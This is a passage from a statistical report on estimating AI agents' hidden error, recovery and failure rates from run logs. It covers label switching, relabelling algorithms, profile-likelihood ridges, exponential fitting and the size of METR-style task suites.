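The study contains some evidence of these missing repairs. For 88 of the runs, people had earlier marked the step that decided the failure, and in 11 of these the annotator chose a later step. In most of those 11, the step people had marked was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure. The comparison also gives a rough idea of how reliable the labels are. The annotator and the people chose the same step in 45% of these runs and were within one step of each other in 59%. Some disagreement is expected because they were asked slightly different questions.

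The failed runs show how an unrepaired error persists. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. An evaluator could use such data to study what makes errors fatal, but estimating q, r or b would also require labels for every error in successful runs.

### Clusters of behaviour

TraceToChain, the software described in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, builds its states automatically instead of relying on labels. It describes each step either by features such as the type of tool, any error code, and whether the step was a retry, or by a language model's numerical summary of the agent's reasoning. It then groups similar steps into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that best separates the steps, and counts moves between clusters.

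The counting is the same as for perfect labels, except that the software adds 1 to the count of every possible move so that moves missing from a small sample do not get a probability of zero. In the made-up log above, this would raise the estimate of b from 1/8 to 2/11 and give the clean state a 1/22 chance of failing directly, a move the three-state chain does not allow.

However, the clusters are types of behaviour, and a retry can be a sensible response to a slow server or the tenth attempt at a command that cannot work. If an agent retries on 5% of its clean steps and 60% of its steps in error, retries are equivalent to the flags analysed above. Counting moves into and out of the "retry" cluster would then give an error rate of 0.086 and a recovery rate of 0.70, when the true rates are 0.03 and 0.25.

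The paper's estimates suggest that its clusters are a poor guide to whether a run is in an error state. In the chain for one agent design, which the paper derives from published summaries of failures, the chance of moving next to failure is 7.2% from "plan", 6.7% from "tool call" and 8.5% from "retry". If "plan" and "tool call" corresponded to the clean state, failure from them would be impossible or at least much rarer.

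The software's test on the sequence of states, which rejected all 15 wrong models in the paper's simulations, would also catch the problem in the retry example. After a single retry, the chance of another on the next step is 30%, but after two in a row it is 43%, because a second retry makes it more likely that the agent is in error. With the example's rates, a few hundred steps should usually be enough for the test to reject a chain in which the next state depends only on the last. The evaluator would then know that the visible states do not fully describe the agent's behavior, but would still not know the hidden rates.

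The problem does not arise in the paper's held-out test on seven simulated frameworks. For each framework, the program generated 400 runs from a known absorbing chain and fitted the model to half of them. Each simulated step had features that encoded its true state with a little random noise. The features of different states were about 18 times as far apart as the noise was wide, so the clusters could recover the states almost perfectly, which is equivalent to having a checker with almost no false alarms or misses.

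The paper acknowledges that success on these runs doesn't show that real agents follow such a chain. It reports that the public failure data it used lack the step-level features the software needs. It suggests hidden Markov models as a natural next step when the simple chain does not fit.

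## Label switching and flat likelihoods in fitted models

The checker's flags identify the agent's rates except for which state is clean and which is error. In the example without fatal errors, the agent moves from clean to error with probability q = 0.03 and back with probability r = 0.25, and the checker flags 5% of clean steps and 60% of steps in error. If we swap the names of the two states, q becomes 0.25, r becomes 0.03, and the flag rates become 60% for "clean" and 5% for "error". In a stationary run, every sequence of flags has the same probability under both sets of values. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values, therefore has two equally high peaks.

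Software that looks for the single best fit converges on one peak of the likelihood, and the evaluator can usually tell from the flag rates which state is which. Label switching does more harm in a Bayesian fit, which combines the likelihood with a prior (a distribution describing the evaluator's earlier beliefs about the parameters) to produce a posterior distribution. The software usually explores the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability, and then reports averages of those values.

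If the prior treats the two states alike, a walk that visits both peaks spends half its time at each. The averages are then (0.03 + 0.25)/2 = 0.14 for both q and r, and 32.5% for both flag rates. With these values the checker would flag 32.5% of steps, but it flagged 10.9%. Stephens (2000) writes in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* that averages of this kind often give "nonsensical answers".

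Averaging the output hides information that is still in it. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) demonstrates this with measurements of 1,000 crabs. Karl Pearson analysed these measurements in 1894 because a colleague suspected that the crabs belonged to two subspecies. When the labels switch freely, the averaged output gives both groups the same average size and every crab about a 50% chance of belonging to either. Yet the posterior for the group averages has two clear peaks, one for each suspected subspecies.

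A model with k interchangeable states has k! copies of each solution, which is 6 for three states and 720 for six. Some models have labels that can switch within states as well. For example, *Identifying the Recurrence of Sleep Apnea Using a Harmonic Hidden Markov Model* (2020) gives each hidden state several frequencies of its own, and both the states and the frequencies can switch labels. A model of an agent with three states and two interchangeable kinds of signal in each would have 3! × 2³ = 48 copies of each solution.

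Jasra and colleagues require the random walk to visit all k! copies, at a minimum, before they judge that it has run long enough. They simulated 100 data points from four groups and ran a standard sampler for 150,000 iterations. Its output looked good, but it had visited only one of the 24 copies. A sampler that temporarily flattens the posterior, so that the walk can cross between peaks, visited 22. Renaming the states at random can also produce the missing copies, but it wouldn't reveal a peak that differs in more than its state names, which the first sampler could also have missed.

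### Renamed states, mirror agents and reordered phases

Two peaks of equal height can mean three different things, and only one of them is label switching.

The solutions with q = 0.03 and q = 0.25 above describe the same agent with its states renamed, so no measurement could tell them apart, and there is no need to.

Suppose the evaluator has an exact survival curve and knows from another source that r = 0.25. The curve then gives q + b = 0.08 and qb = 0.0015, which fits both an agent with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 and an agent with q = 0.05 and b = 0.03. The second agent errs more often but repairs 89% of its errors instead of 83%, so it makes 9.3 errors on average before it fails, compared with 6 for the first. After one step, 95% of the second agent's runs are clean, compared with 97% of the first's. Halving q would raise the mean time to failure to 420 steps for the first agent and 407 for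 the second.

**Reordered phases.** Coxian chains with their phases in different orders can fit the same failure times. In the hospital example, one fit puts triage before treatment and the other puts it after. The two fits describe different mechanisms and have different forward rates, whereas renaming the phases only rearranges the same parameter values.

The evaluator can tell label switching from the other two cases by swapping the names throughout the first solution. If this produces the second solution, both describe the same agent. Otherwise they are separate explanations, and the evaluator should report both. Jasra and colleagues call this genuine multimodality and report meeting it quite often. Applying a remedy for label switching to the mirror agents, such as requiring q to be smaller than b, would mean choosing one of them without evidence.

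In the three-state chain with fatal errors, the clean and error states can't swap labels, because the model allows only the error state to lead directly to failure. Two peaks in the likelihood therefore always represent agents with different underlying rates.

### Remedies and their costs

If every run starts clean, the evaluator can build this into the model to help tell the two hidden states apart. With the correct names, the checker leaves the first step of a run unflagged with probability 0.9335. With the names swapped, the run would start in the state that the checker usually flags, and the probability would be 0.5375. Ten runs that all begin with an unflagged step therefore favour the correct names by a factor of (0.9335/0.5375)¹⁰, or about 250. One very long log would help much less, since it has only one start. The method also assumes that every run starts clean, which is false for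 an agent that begins some runs with a bad plan.

The evaluator can impose an ordering constraint, which renames the states in every draw to satisfy a rule such as "the error state has the higher flag rate". This works well for the running example because the two flag rates, 5% and 60%, are far apart.

The rule has to use a parameter that separates the states. Suppose q and r are both 0.14 for some agent and the evaluator requires q to be smaller than r. Random variation decides which is smaller in each draw, so about half of the draws get the wrong names, and both flag rates again average 32.5%. The rule also makes q and r look different when they are equal. If their draws vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the smaller one averages 0.129 and the larger one 0.151.

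Jasra and colleagues show a similar failure when dividing the velocities of 82 galaxies into six groups. Sorting the groups by average velocity in each draw gave the fifth group an average of 25,620 km/s. A relabelling algorithm, which they trust more, gave 22,860 km/s. They note that imposing a constraint changes the prior, so different constraints produce different models. When an expert knows how the states differ, Jasra and colleagues prefer to put that knowledge directly into the prior. An evaluator who has tested the checker on known errors could do this by giving the two flag rates different priors.

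**Relabelling algorithms.** Stephens proposed choosing the names by computer, one draw at a time. His method, as Jasra and colleagues describe it, would work as follows for an agent's log:

1. For each draw, calculate the probability that each step was clean or in error.
2. Average these probabilities over all draws to get a reference table.
3. For each draw, try every renaming of the states and keep the one whose probabilities are closest to the reference table.
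4. Recalculate the reference table and repeat until no draw changes its names.

The result can depend on the starting point. If exactly half of the draws begin with swapped labels, the reference table has values of about 50% for every step, so neither labeling is closer to it. Jasra and colleagues therefore recommend trying several starting points and choosing the best result.

The algorithm can also take a lot of time and memory. With six states, step 3 compares 720 renamings for each draw, though a faster method exists for a moderate number of states. For 1,000 runs of 100 steps, two states and 10,000 draws, the table in step 1 has two billion entries. Zhu and Fan (2014), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, report that many algorithms of this type are too slow for large datasets and propose a faster one. The *label.switching* software package (Papastamoulis, 2015)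 includes eight relabelling algorithms, so an evaluator can check whether they agree.

An alternative that needs less computation relabels each draw to match the most probable draw as closely as possible. Jasra and colleagues warn that this can give misleading results when there are several genuinely different peaks, because it ignores the smaller ones. They also object to treating relabelling as neutral. In the crab data, Stephens's algorithm put the group with the smaller mean first, which is an ordering constraint that came from the algorithm, not the analyst.

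*Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) notes that relabelling is unnecessary if the quantities of interest don't depend on the labels. In the running example, both copies give q + r = 0.28 and qr = 0.0075, so averaging over both peaks doesn't distort these values. The two rates are then the solutions of x² − 0.28x + 0.0075 = 0, which are 0.03 and 0.25. The predicted share of flagged steps is also the same in both copies. However, none of these summaries shows which rate is the error rate.

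### Matching states across samples and agents

Evaluators who use the bootstrap instead of Bayesian methods to estimate uncertainty have the same problem. They draw runs at random from the logs, with replacement, refit the model to each new sample, and see how much the estimates vary. Any refit may swap the names of the states. Suppose that q is close to 0.03 in most refits but close to 0.25 in the swapped ones. A 95% interval leaves out the highest 2.5% of estimates, so 30 swapped refits in 1,000, or 3%, are enough to raise its upper end to about 0.25.

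*Measuring the Unmeasurable* avoids this by keeping the original clusters of behaviour and assigning each resampled step to the nearest one. The software can instead form new clusters in every sample. This gives wider intervals, as expected, because fixed clusters leave out the uncertainty about where the clusters should be.

Comparing agents also requires matching their clusters. The paper names each cluster after its dominant feature, but the clusters come in a different order for each agent design. The first is "tool call" for ReAct and "plan" for Reflexion, so comparing the first clusters would compare two kinds of behaviour. When clusters are matched by name, the chance of moving next from "retry" to success is 3.4% for ReAct (95% interval 0.4% to 9.2%) and 10.5% for Toolformer (5.7% to 16.4%). The intervals overlap.

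Hidden states can be labeled only by the signals they produce. Suppose the checker's flag rates are 5% and 60% in one agent's two states and 30% and 65% in another's. The second agent's 30% state might be a clean state with more false alarms, or a mild error state in an agent that is almost never clean. One solution is to fit both agents together, with shared flag rates but separate values of q and r. The labels then mean the same thing for both agents, as long as the checker is equally accurate on both.

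### Ridges in the likelihood

Label switching produces separate peaks, but a survival curve produces a continuous ridge. For agent A, the likelihood is equally high for every q from 0.0046 to 0.3254 if b and r change with it. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) shows how to find such ridges with the profile likelihood. The evaluator fixes one parameter, such as q, at a chosen value, adjusts all the others to get the best possible fit, and records how good that fit is. Repeating this for many values of q gives a profile. Raue and colleagues measure the misfit by minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, and distinguish three shapes:

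- If the profile is flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable.
- If the profile has a lowest point but never rises above a threshold in at least one direction, the parameter is practically non-identifiable.
- If the profile rises above the threshold on both sides, the parameter is identifiable, and the crossing points are the ends of its confidence interval.

For a 95% interval on a single parameter, the threshold is 3.84 above the lowest point.

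With enough survival data from agent A, the profile of q is flat along the ridge and rises steeply beyond its ends. In the biological models that Raue and colleagues study, the parameters have no upper limit and a ridge can continue forever, so the confidence interval is infinite. Here the ridge ends where r reaches zero, so the interval is finite. An evaluator who looked only at the interval might mistake it for ordinary uncertainty and collect more runs, but these wouldn't make the interval narrower than the ridge.

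The profile also shows that the data determine the product qb. The best fit has b = 0.025 at q = 0.06 and b = 0.01 at q = 0.15, so qb = 0.0015 in both cases. The evaluator could discover this relation from the fits without doing any algebra.

A common shortcut is to calculate the uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood at the best fit. This amounts to following a straight line from that point, but the ridge is curved. Starting from agent A, doubling q to 0.06 along the straight line gives b = 0, an agent that never fails, while the ridge has b = 0.025 at the same q. Raue and colleagues point out that for a structurally identifiable parameter the curvature always gives a finite interval, so this shortcut can't detect practical non-identifiability.

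### Why a Bayesian fit on a ridge returns its prior

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, and the likelihood is constant along a ridge, so the prior alone determines which points on the ridge are more probable. More data make the ridge narrower, but the likelihood stays constant along it.

Suppose an evaluator has a uniform prior over q, r and b, and unlimited survival data for agent A. The posterior gives more weight to smaller values of q, because the width of the range of b that keeps qb within a tiny distance of 0.0015 is proportional to 1/q. The posterior median of q is √0.0015 ≈ 0.039, and the 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.29.

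A second evaluator has the same data but considers each order of magnitude of q equally likely beforehand. This adds another factor of 1/q to the posterior and lowers the median to 0.009. The first evaluator would be 83% sure that doubling r improves the agent more than cutting q by a third, while the second would be 49% sure. Since both have the same unlimited data, these differences come entirely from their priors.

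A sampler on a ridge can also fail to converge. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2013), in *Joining forces of Bayesian and frequentist methodology*, show that if a parameter is non-identifiable and the prior doesn't constrain it, the posterior may have no finite total, in which case it isn't a probability distribution and the sampler can't converge. This could happen here if no run ever failed and the evaluator used a flat prior on the logarithm of b. Values of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶⁰ for b would fit the data equally well, so the sampler could drift towards ever smaller values.

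They recommend calculating profiles first, adding new kinds of measurement until every parameter is identifiable, and only then sampling. In their example, a model of how a hormone binds to cells, the first set of measurements left four of nine parameters structurally non-identifiable and two practically non-identifiable.

For agent A the likelihood ridge is bounded, so a sampler could converge and pass every standard check even though the data do not determine q. To detect this, the evaluator would need to compare the posterior with the prior or refit the model with a different prior.

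### Telling one exponential from two

Even the quantities that a survival curve fixes in principle can be hard to estimate. Agent A's curve is

S_N = 1.014 × 0.9954^N − 0.014 × 0.675^N,

and the evidence that there is a second state besides clean lies in the small second term and in the 0.014 by which the first weight exceeds 1. If the agent had only one working state, the curve might be 0.9954^N. At ten steps, agent A's curve is at 0.9683 and the pure exponential at 0.9548, a gap of 0.0134. With n runs, the standard error of an observed survival rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the gap to equal two standard errors, n must be 4p(1 − p)/0.0134², which is about 680 if p is 0.9683 and 950 if p is 0.9548. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

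| Steps | Agent A | Pure exponential | Gap | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.0120 | 300–620 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.955 | 0.0134 | 680–950 |
| 20 | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.0131 | 1,600–1,900 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.0114 | 4,800–5,000 |
| 100 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.0091 | about 11,300 |

Longer tasks make it harder to see the second term, because the gap shrinks slowly while the random variation in the results grows.

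These numbers are optimistic for two reasons. First, a gap of two standard errors gives only about an even chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance at ten steps takes about 1,700 runs. Second, the calculation assumes that the evaluator already knows 0.9954. If the evaluator has to estimate it from 100-step runs, the gap at ten steps shrinks to 0.0121, and reaching two standard errors takes about 1,000 runs at each length.

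Detecting the second state is also much easier than measuring how quickly errors end. An evaluator who knew 0.9954 exactly would need about 20,000 ten-step runs to estimate σ = q + r + b with a 10% relative standard error.

### Small errors and large consequences

With exact data, σ is 2 minus the ratio of the share of runs that fail on step 3 to the share that fail on step 2, which gives 0.33 for agent A. If the evaluator measures survival after two steps as 0.9980 instead of 0.9985, and everything else is exact, the shares become 0.0020 for step 2 and 0.002005 for step 3, and the estimate of σ rises to 1.00. Estimating σ this way with a standard error of a tenth of its true value would take about 2.7 million runs.

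Fitting sums of exponentials is a classic example of an ill-conditioned problem, one where small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. *A modified Prony algorithm for exponential function fitting* says the problem is well known to be numerically difficult and that general-purpose software often has trouble finding the best fit. *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* (2025) proves that recovering the exponents from equally spaced measurements is well-posed if the noise is small enough.

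The mathematician Cornelius Lanczos gave a famous example in his 1956 book *Applied Analysis*. The United States standards agency NIST uses it, in a dataset called *Lanczos3*, to test curve-fitting software. The 24 data points come from the curve

0.0951e^(−x) + 0.8607e^(−3x) + 1.5576e^(−5x).

The sum of two exponentials 2.202e^(−4.45x) + 0.305e^(−1.58x) gives almost the same curve as the true sum of three, whose decay rates are 1, 3 and 5. Both curves start at about 2.51 and never differ by more than 0.0064, so they overlap on a graph. Yet neither of the two-exponential formula's decay rates, 4.45 and 1.58, matches a true one.

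NIST's data are accurate to five digits, and NIST rates the problem as one of its easier ones at that precision. Pass rates are far less accurate. Measuring a survival rate of 64% with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 9,200 runs, and reducing the standard error to 0.00001 would take more than two billion. If an agent had two kinds of error that lasted for different lengths of time, its survival curve would contain three exponentials. An evaluator would probably find only one or two, and their decay rates would not match any of the agent's actual states.

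The clean-finish curve has the same problem. Estimating b from three-step tasks with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 45 million runs, even if q and r were known. Spreading out the task lengths is much better. With about 10,500 runs at each of 1, 10 and 100 steps, the evaluator could estimate each rate with a standard error of at most a tenth of its value. Perfect step labels would give the same precision from 95 runs, each continued until failure.

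### The size of real task suites

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which METR's tracker lists as the current version, expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The suite is larger than many others but still small for estimating hidden error and recovery rates. If an evaluator ran agent A once on each of 228 ten-step tasks, the gap between its survival curve and the pure exponential would be only about one standard error.

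The profile likelihood leads to the same conclusion. With 228 runs, removing the second exponential would increase the misfit by about 1.1 on average, far below the threshold of 3.84, so the size of the second term would be practically non-identifiable by Raue and colleagues' definition. Reaching the threshold would take about 820 runs.

This comparison makes the suite look more informative than it is, because METR's tasks vary widely in length and only a few are near any given length. If the 31 longest tasks took agent A 100 steps each, the standard error of its survival rate on them would be 0.086, nearly ten times the gap. Running each task several times would help less than adding new tasks, because runs of the same task share its difficulty. METR also measures length as the work a task requires. Under that measure, the three-state chain predicts exactly exponential survival, so no number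 of tasks would reveal the error state.

A suite can also become too easy to measure an agent's limits. If an agent passed all 31 of the longest tasks, we could be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks was above 91%, but the results would put no upper limit on its time horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated.

When the data constrain a fit so weakly, the analyst's choices matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake involving regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values that acts much like a prior. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, as one would expect if the likelihood is flatter for the strongest models, which fail too few tasks to show where their success rate starts to fall.
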